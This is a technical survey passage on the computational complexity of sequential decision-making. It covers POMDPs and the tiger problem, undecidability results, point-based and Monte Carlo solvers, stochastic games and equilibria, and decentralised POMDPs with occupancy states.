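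where the second sum runs over observations. The contraction argument for value iteration still works. But a belief is a list of n probabilities, so there are infinitely many beliefs, and no table can hold a value for each of them.

The conversion also assumes that the agent never forgets its belief and that T, O and R don't depend on its policy. Agents that forget, or that others copy, need a different analysis.

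### The tiger problem

The standard small example is the tiger problem from *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994). An agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

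Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so a sound from the left simply changes p to

0.85p / (0.85p + 0.15(1 − p)).

A first sound from the left raises p from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97. A sound from the right cancels a sound from the left, so the belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other.

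The expected immediate reward for opening the right-hand door is 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100. This is −45 before any listening, −6.5 after one sound from the left and about +6.7 after two. A third sound from the left would raise it to 9.4, but listening again has a reward of −1, delays the treasure and may produce a sound from the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to listen until one side has produced two more sounds than the other, then open the opposite door. Its expected discounted reward from the start is about 8.5.

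Hiding the state greatly reduces the reward an agent can collect here. An agent that could see the tiger would collect 10 at every step, for a total of 100. An agent that reacted only to the latest sound would do best to listen at every step, for a total of −10, because opening a door based on one sound loses 6.5 on average.

### Policy trees and linear pieces

With a finite number of steps left, the optimal value function is piecewise linear and convex, even though there are infinitely many beliefs. With two states, this means its graph consists of straight segments whose slopes never decrease from left to right. A policy for t steps is a tree whose root gives the first action, and each possible observation leads along a branch to the next action. Starting from a given state, a tree has a fixed expected reward. Its value in a belief is the average of these rewards weighted by b(s), so it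 is a linear function of the belief. The agent picks the best tree for its belief, so the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which gives it this shape.

With one step left in the tiger problem, there are three trees and three segments: listening is worth −1, and the doors are worth 110p − 100 and 10 − 110p. With two steps left and no discounting, the best trees are:

- Listen twice, for −2.
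- Listen, then open the right-hand door if the sound comes from the left and listen again otherwise, for 24.2p − 16.85.
- Open the right-hand door at once and then listen, for 110p − 101.
- The mirror images of the last two.

Listening twice is best when p is between 0.39 and 0.61, and opening a door at once is best only when the agent is more than 98% sure where the tiger is. The value is lowest when p is 0.5, where the agent knows least, and rises as p approaches 0 or 1. Kaelbling and colleagues connect this to the value of information, since an agent should gather information when the gain from being more certain exceeds the reward it gives up to do so.

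In the tiger problem, the number of trees grows from 3 for one step to 27 for two, 2,187 for three, more than 14 million for four and more than 600 trillion for five. Value iteration can use linear programming to find and discard every tree that is not the best for any belief. If m trees remain for t − 1 steps, there are |A| × m^|Ω| candidates for t steps, because each candidate combines a first action with one of the m trees for each observation. Only five of the 27 two-step candidates in the tiger problem are needed, but such savings are not guaranteed in general.

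There is probably no algorithm that does each iteration in time polynomial in the number of useful trees before and after it. Kaelbling and colleagues report that such an algorithm would imply that NP equals RP, the class of yes-or-no problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time if they may sometimes wrongly answer "no" but never wrongly answer "yes". Their witness algorithm builds a separate set of trees for each first action, and runs in polynomial time when all of those sets are small. The sets can be exponentially larger than the final one, though Kaelbling and colleagues report that this seems rare in practice.

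### Finite horizons

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that hiding the state makes planning PSPACE-complete for POMDPs that are written out as tables and have a finite horizon no longer than the table.

The hardness proof starts from quantified formulas, such as "for some x₁, whatever x₂ is, there is an x₃ such that all of these clauses are true". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. In the corresponding POMDP, one clause is chosen at random at the start and hidden from the agent. The agent then chooses x₁, a coin flip that it can see sets x₂, the agent chooses x₃, and so on. The hidden state records only which clause was chosen, which variable is next and whether the clause has come out true yet, so the POMDP's transition table is small. At the end, the agent receives a penalty of 1 if the clause is false. Because it doesn't know which clause was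 chosen, it can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if it can make all of them true whatever the coin flips are, which is possible exactly when the formula is true. If the agent could see the clause, it would have to satisfy only that one, which is easy.

The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can search the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, reusing its memory, though this takes exponential time.

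### Infinite horizons and undecidability

With no limit on the horizon, no algorithm can decide whether a POMDP has a policy with a value above a given number. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* by adapting a result about the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string of letters and moves at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. The emptiness problem is to decide whether any string makes the automaton finish in an accepting state with probability above a threshold such as 1/2.

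*Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) points out that a probabilistic automaton is a POMDP in which every state gives the same observation. The actions are the letters, and since the agent learns nothing along the way, a deterministic policy is a string. A simple version of the reduction adds a "stop" action, with reward 1 in an accepting state and −1 in any other, and sets all other rewards to zero. With discount factor γ, stopping after a string of k letters that the automaton accepts with probability p has value γᵏ(2p − 1), and never stopping has value 0. Some policy therefore has a positive value exactly when the automaton accepts some string with probability above 1/2. Randomising doesn't help, because the value of a randomised policy is an average over strings.

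Emptiness is undecidable because an automaton can check solutions to the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about pairs of words. The aim is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first words joined together equal the second words joined together. For the pairs (1, 111), (10111, 10) and (10, 0), the sequence 2, 1, 1, 3 works, since both the first words and the second words join to give 101111110. No algorithm can tell in general whether a list of pairs has a solution, because there is no limit on how long the shortest solution might be.

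Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, gives a compact version of the proof. He recodes the words as strings of decimal digits and reads each joined string as a number between 0 and 1. Each letter of the automaton appends one pair of words through matrix multiplication. The acceptance probability exceeds the threshold exactly when the squared difference between the two numbers is smaller than a tiny correction term, and he chooses the coding so that this happens only if the strings are identical. The automaton needs only seven states and can even be fixed in advance, so that only the probabilities of its starting states vary between instances. In POMDP terms, there is a single small blind decision problem for which no algorithm can answer the value question for every initial belief.

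The longer journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), covers discounted reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward and the avoidance of bad states. It also rules out approximation, but only for undiscounted objectives, a restriction that the abstract of the 1999 paper omits. For those objectives, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), no algorithm can even distinguish automata that accept some string with probability at least 1 − ε from automata that accept every string with probability at most ε. The quantitative questions also remain undecidable if the agent may use only finite memory, provided the amount is not fixed in advance.

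Deciding whether the agent can reach a goal with probability exactly 1 is easier. The answer depends only on which states have nonzero probability in its belief, and n states have only 2ⁿ subsets. This problem is EXP-complete. Whether the agent can reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is undecidable, because the answer also depends on the size of each probability.

### Cutting off the horizon

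Discounted values are a special case, because an algorithm can compute them to any accuracy even though it can't always compare them with a threshold. If no reward is larger than M in size, the rewards after step H change the value by at most γᴴM/(1 − γ), so planning for only H steps gives the optimal value to within that error. In the tiger problem M is 100, so with γ = 0.9 a horizon of 88 steps keeps the error below 0.1.

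This is consistent with the undecidability result. In the reduction above, the optimal value is either exactly 0 or a positive number that may be arbitrarily small, because the string that achieves it may be arbitrarily long. If the value is positive, calculating over a long enough horizon will show that it is. If it is 0, each longer calculation only lowers the upper bound, and the algorithm never establishes that the value is 0. A value within 0.001 of the optimum is good enough for most practical purposes, so undecidability is less of an obstacle for discounted POMDPs than it may sound. Undiscounted problems can't be approximated this way, because a reward a million steps away counts as much as one now.

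The cut-off makes planning possible but not necessarily practical. If the discount factor and the accuracy relative to M are fixed, so is H, and a planner can search all (|A| × |Ω|)ᴴ histories in time polynomial in the size of the table. The tiger problem has 6⁸⁸ histories, which is more than 10⁶⁸. Most of them lead to the same few beliefs, because after 88 steps the lead of one side over the other can take only 177 values. In other problems, nearly every history may lead to a different belief. As γ approaches 1, H grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

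Finding a policy that is guaranteed to be close to optimal is also hard in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best. Some of these results are unconditional, and others hold unless P equals a class such as NP or PSPACE.

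### Small policies

An optimal policy may also be infinitely large, as Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999) note in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*. They therefore search for the best finite-state controller of a given size, which is a graph where each node specifies an action and each observation leads from one node to another. The best policy for the tiger problem is a controller with five nodes, three for listening and two for opening a door. The current node records how many more times the agent has heard the tiger behind one door than behind the other. While it acts, the agent only has to keep track of this node instead of a belief state.

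Finding the best small controller is still hard. As Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) review in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, choosing the best deterministic memoryless policy, which reacts only to the latest observation, is NP-complete. Choosing the best deterministic controller of polynomial size is also NP-complete. Solving linear equations is enough to check a proposed controller, which puts the problem in NP.

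Randomising can greatly improve a policy that has to be small. Vlassis and colleagues study the simplest case, a blind controller that chooses actions with the same probabilities at every step. One of their constructions amounts to an agent that starts in an unknown room. Room i gives a penalty of cᵢ per step, and only action i leads out. Suppose there are two equally likely rooms with penalties 1 and 2, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Always taking action 2 gives an expected discounted penalty of 6, because an agent that starts in room 1 never leaves. Taking actions 1 and 2 with the best probabilities, about 0.395 and 0.605, reduces this to 2.65. The exact probabilities are irrational because they involve √2.

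Finding the best randomized blind controller is NP-hard, even though there is only one deterministic blind controller per action. The proof uses the independent-set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. Each point becomes a state and also an action that moves the agent to that point. The agent receives a penalty whenever its current and next points are the same or linked. The blind controller with the lowest penalty chooses with equal probability among the points in a largest unlinked set, so the size of that set can be calculated from the penalty.

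Because of such irrational probabilities, the problem is not known to be in NP. With many rooms, comparing the optimal cost with a target means comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, and nobody knows how to do that in NP. The problem is in ∃ℝ, however, because the policy's probabilities and the expected time in each state are real numbers that satisfy polynomial equations. Sebastian Junges, Joost-Pieter Katoen and colleagues later proved that a version in which a memoryless policy has to reach a goal with a given probability is ∃ℝ-complete.

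*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that choosing a policy with a short description is NP^PP-complete for finite horizons. PP contains questions about whether a randomised computation succeeds more often than not, and NP^PP contains the problems whose proofs an algorithm can check quickly if it gets instant answers to such questions. NP^PP lies inside PSPACE, so requiring a short description may make the problem easier, though not easy.

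### Point-based solvers

Most of the computation in exact value iteration goes to beliefs that the agent will never hold. Point-based methods pick a limited set of beliefs and, at each iteration, keep only the linear piece of the value function that is best at each one. A piece that is best at one belief is usually good at nearby beliefs too. The number of pieces can't exceed the number of chosen beliefs, which keeps the work per iteration polynomial. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), from 2003, chooses beliefs by simulating what the agent might experience, and its error shrinks as they cover the reachable beliefs more densely. Its main test was a game of robotic laser tag with 870 states, at a time when exact methods struggled with a few dozen.

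Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced in 2004, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the optimal value and explores where the gap between them is widest. The gap at the starting belief is the most by which the current policy can fall short of optimal. Smith and Simmons tested HSVI on a problem in which a rover has to find valuable rocks on a grid. With a 7 × 7 grid and eight rocks, each good or bad, the problem has 12,545 states (49 × 2⁸, plus one for the exit). SARSOP, which Hanna Kurniawati, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee published in 2008, concentrates on beliefs that a nearly optimal policy would reach. It solved navigation, grasping and tracking tasks with thousands of states.

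### Monte Carlo tree planners

Online planners extend the sampling approach for MDPs to hidden states. They search again from the current belief after every observation. POMCP, by David Silver and Joel Veness (2010), represents a belief by a collection of sampled states. It repeatedly picks one of these states, simulates a possible future and records which actions did well after which observations. Such a search depends little on the number of states, so Silver and Veness could apply it to battleships on a 10 × 10 board, with about 10¹⁸ states, and to a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts and about 10⁵⁶ states.

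The search can still branch too much. With 30 possible observations at each step, ten steps allow about 6 × 10¹⁴ observation sequences for each sequence of actions. DESPOT (Somani, Ye, Hsu and Lee, 2013) samples a few hundred scenarios, with their random outcomes fixed in advance, and includes only the observations that occur in at least one of them. The number of action sequences still grows exponentially with search depth, but each has at most as many observation sequences as there are scenarios. One of the test problems was the rover with a 15 × 15 grid and 15 rocks, which has about 7.4 million states.

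These sizes aren't comparable with those of the point-based solvers. POMCP converges to the optimal action in the limit, but when it chooses a move in Pac-Man after a second or so, nobody knows how far from optimal the move is. Raskin (2026) tries to combine the speed of sampling with a guarantee. The method uses Dana Angluin's L* algorithm to learn a finite-state controller from examples of good behaviour supplied by a sampling planner. A model checker, a program that exhaustively verifies properties of finite systems, then tests the controller, and any failure gives the learner a new example. The method is guaranteed to find a controller only if a finite one can reproduce what the sampling planner does, which is true of the tiger problem but not of POMDPs in general.

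### When hidden state is tractable

In some POMDPs, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs. If transitions and observations are deterministic and only the starting state is unknown, then each possible starting state leads to exactly one current state, unless the observations have ruled it out. With n states there are at most (n + 1)ⁿ beliefs, so the problem is decidable, though solving it still takes a lot of computation.

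In 2025, Marius Belly, Nathanaël Fijalkow and colleagues described a broader decidable class, called revealing POMDPs, in which the agent is certain to learn the exact state again sooner or later, whatever it does. For the strongest form of this condition, they gave an exact algorithm that decides whether the agent can satisfy a long-run requirement with probability 1. The algorithm tracks only which states are possible, so a finite MDP replaces the infinite space of beliefs. Deciding whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to certain success is undecidable in general, but NP-complete for policies with a fixed amount of memory.

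The most general positive result about the value of a policy comes from *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), by Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi. They require every observation to be at least somewhat informative. Formally, for some κ > 0, whenever two beliefs differ by some amount, the observation probabilities under them must differ by at least κ times that amount. If an agent heard the tiger with 85% accuracy after every action, κ would be 0.7, because raising p by 0.1 would raise the probability of a sound from the left by 0.07.

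Under this condition, old information quickly becomes irrelevant. Two agents that start with different beliefs but see the same observations soon agree about the state. A nearly optimal policy therefore needs only a window of recent actions and observations, whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of states and of the horizon. Treating each possible window as a state gives an ordinary MDP of quasi-polynomial size, meaning a size like n^(log n). For n = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. If satisfiability takes exponential time, no algorithm can do much better, so planning takes more than polynomial time even with reliably informative sensors.

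An embedded agent that can lose its sensors fails both conditions. Once a robot's only camera has broken, beliefs that place it in different rooms predict exactly the same observations, so κ is 0, and the robot may never again find out where it is. The agent can influence whether this happens, but the theorem of Golowich and colleagues requires its condition to hold in every state, including states a good policy would avoid.

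## What do other agents add to the difficulty?

An embedded agent usually shares its world with other agents. If they behave in a fixed and known way, a planner can treat them as part of the environment, and the results for MDPs and POMDPs apply. If they also choose policies, each agent's best policy may depend on what the others choose, so "the optimal policy" is no longer well defined.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the standard model of this situation, the stochastic game, in 1953. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022), each of m players has its own set of actions and its own reward function rᵢ. At each step all players see the state s and choose actions simultaneously. Their joint action a = (a₁, …, aₘ) determines every player's reward rᵢ(s, a) and the probability T(s, a, s′) of each next state. A stochastic game with one player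 is an MDP, and one with a single state and a single step is a normal-form game, which is a table of payoffs.

### Best responses and equilibria

Suppose every player except i follows a stationary policy, which chooses an action, possibly at random, from the current state alone. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, explain that player i then faces an ordinary MDP with transition probabilities

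Tᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over the other players' joint actions a₋ᵢ, and π₋ᵢ gives the probability of each. An optimal policy for this MDP is a best response to the others, and computing one takes polynomial time. But if the others change their policies, the MDP changes, and the best response usually changes with it.

A Nash equilibrium is a list of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. Shapley proved that every two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium in stationary policies. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Fink extended this to any number of players with any rewards.

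An equilibrium gives a player less guidance than an optimal policy does. Following it is only sure to be a good choice if the other players follow the same equilibrium, and a game can have several equilibria with very different rewards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a higher reward in that step, but both players get more if both cooperate than if both defect. With stationary policies, the only equilibrium is for both to defect forever. If the players can remember one step, they can both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. Both then always cooperate, and this is also an equilibrium if they give future rewards enough weight.

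Zhu and Lin prove that a player whose opponents remember the last K steps can respond optimally by remembering K steps too. This result does not hold if the opponent is drawn at random from several known types. The best response may need unbounded memory and is computationally hard to find. The opponent's type is hidden from the player, who is in effect solving a POMDP.

### Zero-sum games and Shapley's operator

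In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's reward is the other's loss, and a policy can still be optimal in a modified sense. Each state has a value, which is both the most that the maximising player can guarantee and the least to which the minimising player can hold the maximising player. An equilibrium policy guarantees this value even if the opponent doesn't follow the equilibrium.

Shapley's method for computing the values is value iteration with one change. Bellman's equation takes a maximum over actions, and Shapley's operator instead takes the value of a small matrix game:

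Vₜ₊₁(s) = val [ R(s, a, b) + γ Σ T(s, a, b, s′) Vₜ(s′) ].

The expression in brackets is a matrix with one row per action a of the maximising player and one column per action b of the minimising player. Its value, val, is the largest expected payoff the maximising player can guarantee by randomising over the rows. A linear program computes this value.

For example, suppose a smuggler crosses a border every night by a northern or a southern pass, and a patrol watches one of the two. A load is worth 10 by the northern pass and 6 by the southern one. If the patrol catches the smuggler, the game ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Starting from V₀ = 0, the matrix is:

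| | Patrol watches north | Patrol watches south |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler goes north | 0 | 10 |
| Smuggler goes south | 6 | 0 |

If the smuggler goes north with probability p, the expected reward is 6(1 − p) when the patrol watches north and 10p when it watches south. The patrol can choose whichever is smaller, so the smuggler does best to make them equal. This gives p = 3/8 and V₁ = 3.75. In the next update, the smuggler can expect another 0.9 × 3.75 = 3.375 after getting through, so the entries 10 and 6 become 13.375 and 9.375. This gives V₂ ≈ 5.51. The values converge to about 7.02, where the smuggler goes north 43% of the time.

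An MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but here a smuggler who doesn't randomise earns nothing, because a patrol that knows the policy makes an arrest on the first night. The game also differs from an MDP in that its exact value, (20/99)(√1501 − 4), is irrational even though every number in the problem is a short fraction.

The contraction argument still works. If no entry of a matrix rises by more than d, no randomised strategy can guarantee more than d extra, so the value rises by at most d. Discounting then shrinks differences by a factor of γ, as in an MDP. With a fixed discount factor, a planner can therefore approximate the values of any zero-sum stochastic game in polynomial time.

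### Turn-based games

In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state, so neither player needs to randomise to conceal a simultaneous choice. Strategy iteration, a generalisation of policy iteration, solves these games. It fixes the maximiser's policy, solves the MDP that the minimiser then faces, and uses the resulting values to improve the maximiser's policy. Hansen and colleagues proved that the bound they found for policy iteration on MDPs also holds for strategy iteration, making it the first strongly polynomial algorithm for turn-based stochastic games with a fixed discount factor.

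Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm when the discount factor is part of the input or when there is no discounting. Anne Condon studied the simplest undiscounted case in *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992). In her simple stochastic games, a token moves around a graph. At some vertices the maximiser chooses where it goes next, at others the minimiser does, and at the rest it moves according to a coin flip. The maximiser wins if the token reaches a vertex called the 1-sink, and the minimiser wins if it reaches the 0-sink.

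Condon showed that deciding who has the better chance of winning is in both NP and co-NP. A proof consists of one deterministic stationary policy for each player. A checker solves linear equations to find the value of every state under these policies, then tests whether the values satisfy the Bellman equations, with a maximum in one player's states and a minimum in the other's. If they do, they are the values of the game, so the same proof can establish either a "yes" or a "no". This requires the game to be certain to end, which a small alteration can ensure. The problem therefore can't be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025) uses the same kind of argument for a larger class of games.

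Linear programming solves MDPs, but the method doesn't extend to games with a minimising player. In an MDP, the constraints keep each state's value at least as high as the value of every action there, so minimising the sum of the state values lowers each one to the value of its best action. In the minimiser's states the inequalities are reversed, and nobody has found a linear objective that gives the correct values in both players' states.

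In *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games*, Zwick (2026) analyses the fastest known randomised algorithm for these games. It removes a random action that the current policy doesn't use, solves the smaller game recursively, and checks whether the removed action would improve the result. If so, it switches to that action and continues with the whole game. When one player controls n states with two actions in each, the expected number of improvement steps is at most e^(2√n). For 100 states, this is fewer than 500 million steps, compared with more than 10³⁰ policies. Zwick says that whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is still a major open problem.

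Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, study how rare the hard cases are. In their model, an adversary designs a game with deterministic transitions, and then random noise slightly changes every reward. They prove that a variant of policy iteration takes polynomial time on average over the noise. Previous work had proved polynomial time only with high probability, and only for games in which every state has the same long-run value. Bounding the average is a stronger guarantee here because the noise is drawn once, so an algorithm can't try again after an unlucky draw.

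The result doesn't extend to games with random transitions. Asadi and colleagues note that policy iteration can take more than polynomial time even on slightly perturbed MDPs. Linear programming can still solve MDPs in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the games.

### Simultaneous moves over a long horizon

Simultaneous moves add a further difficulty when there is no discounting, because players may have to randomise with probabilities so small that writing them down takes exponentially many digits. If the objective is the long-run average reward, they may also need infinite memory. In these cases, a short proof can't simply list the policies.

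Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, recount a 2004 claim that approximating the value for a fixed error is nevertheless in NP and co-NP when the aim is to reach a target. Other researchers found a mistake in the argument four years later. Later work represented the tiny probabilities compactly, but checking a proof about a game's value still required instant answers to NP questions. Asadi and Chatterjee remove that requirement and show that deciding whether the value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold is in both NP and co-NP, for long-run averages as well as for reaching a target. Computing an approximate value is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution checkable in polynomial time.

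Comparing the exact value with a threshold is probably harder, because the value may be irrational. Asadi and Chatterjee show that both this problem and its complement are in ∃ℝ. The best previous bound for long-run averages was PSPACE. They also show that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a number given by a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications is positive. Such a list can produce a very long number. For example, squaring 2 thirty times gives a number with about a billion binary digits.

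### General rewards and correlated equilibria

When the players' interests are neither opposed nor identical, computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even in a game with a single state. For two-player normal-form games, the problem is PPAD-complete. It becomes easier if the players can coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a traffic light. The signal selects a joint action, and each player receives its part as a recommendation. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying after hearing its recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal and follow another policy. Both conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a linear program can find either kind of equilibrium in a normal-form game.

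Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a coarse correlated equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard for stochastic games, even with two players who take turns, a constant discount factor and a constant approximation error. Their result is unconditional when the equilibrium condition must hold from every state. If the condition only has to hold on average over the starting states, the result relies on an additional conjecture about PPAD.

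The signal doesn't help when the players take turns. Only one player's action matters in each state, so there is nothing to coordinate within a state. A stationary policy draws a new signal at every step, so the signal can't coordinate choices across states either. Every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore amounts to a Nash equilibrium. In the hardness proofs, the probability that a player chooses a particular action represents a value in a circuit, and the rewards ensure that every equilibrium satisfies the circuit's gates.

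*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that taking turns isn't essential to the difficulty. In the two-player games it covers, both players' actions affect the rewards, but only one player's actions affect the transitions. The signal can then produce equilibria that aren't Nash equilibria, but finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player. Finding one becomes easy if the actions of the player who controls the transitions don't affect the rewards. The other players can then find an equilibrium in each state separately, and the controlling player solves an MDP.

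Policies that also depend on the number of steps taken avoid the problem. Backward induction starts at a final step H, finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of the one-step game in each state, and uses the equilibrium payoffs as the future values at the previous step. With γ = 0.9 and values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, about 46 steps are enough to keep the error from ignoring later rewards below 0.01.

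In an MDP, repeating this backward step leads to a stationary policy because the values converge. With other agents, the one-step game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a small change in the future values can alter which equilibria exist. The policies for successive steps may therefore never converge.

Players can also learn such equilibria without knowing the game. V-learning does so efficiently, but its policies depend on the history of play. Daskalakis and colleagues introduced SPoCMAR, which learns policies that depend only on the state and the step number. The experience it needs grows linearly with the number of players, whereas earlier methods for such policies needed exponentially more. An agent that can track the step number can therefore avoid the hardness of stationary equilibria, provided the other players also follow the equilibrium.

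### A common goal and separate observations

Other agents can make planning hard even when their interests don't conflict. In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), the agents share a single reward, but each must act on its own observations alone. A solution is a joint policy, which gives each agent a rule that maps its own history to an action.

If every agent could see the state, the problem would be an MDP whose actions are the joint actions. Amato (2026) points out in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that its policy is easy to divide up, because each agent can look up the joint action for the current state and carry out its own part. The only added difficulty is the size of the table, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions.

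When agents receive separate observations, a belief about the state is no longer enough to choose an action. Suppose two agents face the tiger problem, each listens separately, and opening different doors is disastrous. After hearing the tiger on the left once, an agent assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being there. But the probability that its partner also heard the tiger on the left is only 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The agent therefore has to predict what its partner will do after each possible sound, and the partner's best policy depends on the agent's policy in the same way.

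Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that the decision problem for Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. A planner for an ordinary POMDP can search the tree of histories one branch at a time, because what the agent does after one observation doesn't restrict what it does after another. In a Dec-POMDP, an agent has to take the same action in every branch where its own observations are the same, even if the other agents' observations differ. A planner may therefore have to fix the whole joint policy, which can be exponentially large, before it can evaluate any of it.

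The hardness proof uses a tiling problem. The input is a list of tile types, rules about which types may be adjacent horizontally and vertically, a required tile for the top left corner, and the width n of a square grid. The problem is to decide whether some tiling of the grid obeys all the rules. It is NEXP-complete because n is written in binary, so a short input can describe an enormous grid.

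In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, the environment chooses two positions on the grid at random. It reveals one position to each agent, bit by bit, and each agent then names a tile. The agents lose 1 point if their answers break any of these rules:

- If the positions are the same, the tiles must be the same.
- If the first position is the top left corner, the first agent must name the required tile.
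- If the second position is directly to the right of the first or directly below it, the two tiles must be allowed to go together in that arrangement.

If a valid tiling exists, both agents can follow it and never lose a point. Conversely, if they never lose a point, the first rule ensures that they are using the same tiling, and the other rules ensure that it is valid. This works because each agent sees only its own position. If one agent could see both, it could choose tiles to suit each pair of positions, and the answers wouldn't have to come from any consistent tiling.

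The Dec-POMDP also has to be small. A grid 1,024 tiles wide has over a million positions, but the environment needs only 40 steps to choose two of them. It alternates between the bits of the two positions and keeps track only of whether the positions could still be equal or adjacent, which takes few states. The agents, however, need a policy that specifies a tile for each of the million positions.

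Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them. The same is widely believed but not proven for finite-horizon POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues expect that solving Dec-POMDPs takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The two-agent tiger problem has 3³⁰ joint policies, or about 206 trillion, with a horizon of only four steps. Infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are undecidable, because infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable and a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent.

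In the tiling construction, a joint policy that fails on only one pair of positions loses very little reward on average, so the proof alone doesn't rule out an easy way to find nearly optimal policies. In 2003, Zinovi Rabinovich, Claudia Goldman and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed that finding a nearly optimal joint policy is also NEXP-hard.

Allen (2009) notes in *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments* that planning for a group is equivalent to planning for a single agent if communication is free and instantaneous. The agents must actually share their observations, even if the combined observations would reveal the state. Bernstein and colleagues showed this for three agents by adding an agent that sees the whole state but cannot act, and their 2002 journal version extended the result to two agents. Restricting how the agents can affect one another sometimes lowers the worst-case complexity,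 but Allen found that several popular restrictions leave the problem intractable.

In a partially observable stochastic game, agents can have different rewards as well as different observations. In *Competition Adds Complexity* (2007), Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk proved that for two competing teams, deciding whether one team has a joint policy with positive expected reward, whatever the other team does, is complete for NEXP^NP. A problem is in this class if every yes answer has a proof, at most exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time when it gets instant answers to NP questions. Here the proof is the first team's joint policy, and the NP question is whether the other team has a reply that defeats it. The question can be exponentially long because both teams' policies can be.

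### Occupancy states

A Dec-POMDP can still be rewritten as an MDP in which the decision-maker is a planner rather than any of the agents. The planner chooses the joint policy in advance, one step at a time, without seeing any observations. It knows which rules it has already given the agents, so it can compute the probability σ(s, h₁, h₂) that the state is s and the two agents have histories h₁ and h₂. This distribution is called the occupancy state.

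The planner's next action is a pair of rules, δ₁ and δ₂, that tell each agent what to do after each of its possible histories. If a₁ = δ₁(h₁) and a₂ = δ₂(h₂), and the agents then observe o₁ and o₂, the new occupancy state is

σ′(s′, h₁a₁o₁, h₂a₂o₂) = Σ σ(s, h₁, h₂) T(s, a₁, a₂, s′) O(s′, a₁, a₂, o₁, o₂),

where the sum runs over s. A belief update divides by the probability of what the agent observed, but the planner observes nothing, so there is no division and no randomness. The occupancy state and the chosen rules determine the next occupancy state exactly. They also determine the expected reward, so the result is a deterministic MDP. Garrido-Merchán classes this as an exact reduction, because it preserves both the values and the solutions, and credits it to Jilles Dibangoye and colleagues.

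The reduced problem is still hard. After both agents in the tiger problem have listened four times, each has 16 possible histories, so the occupancy state contains 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 probabilities. Three actions are available after each history, so the planner must choose among 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, pairs of rules for that step alone. Both numbers grow with the horizon.

The planner gains a Bellman equation and a value function that is again piecewise linear and convex. This let Dibangoye and colleagues adapt heuristic search value iteration from POMDPs, along with its bounds on the distance from optimal. The method requires the transition and observation probabilities, so it works for planning but not, by itself, for learning.

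### When the other agents are learning

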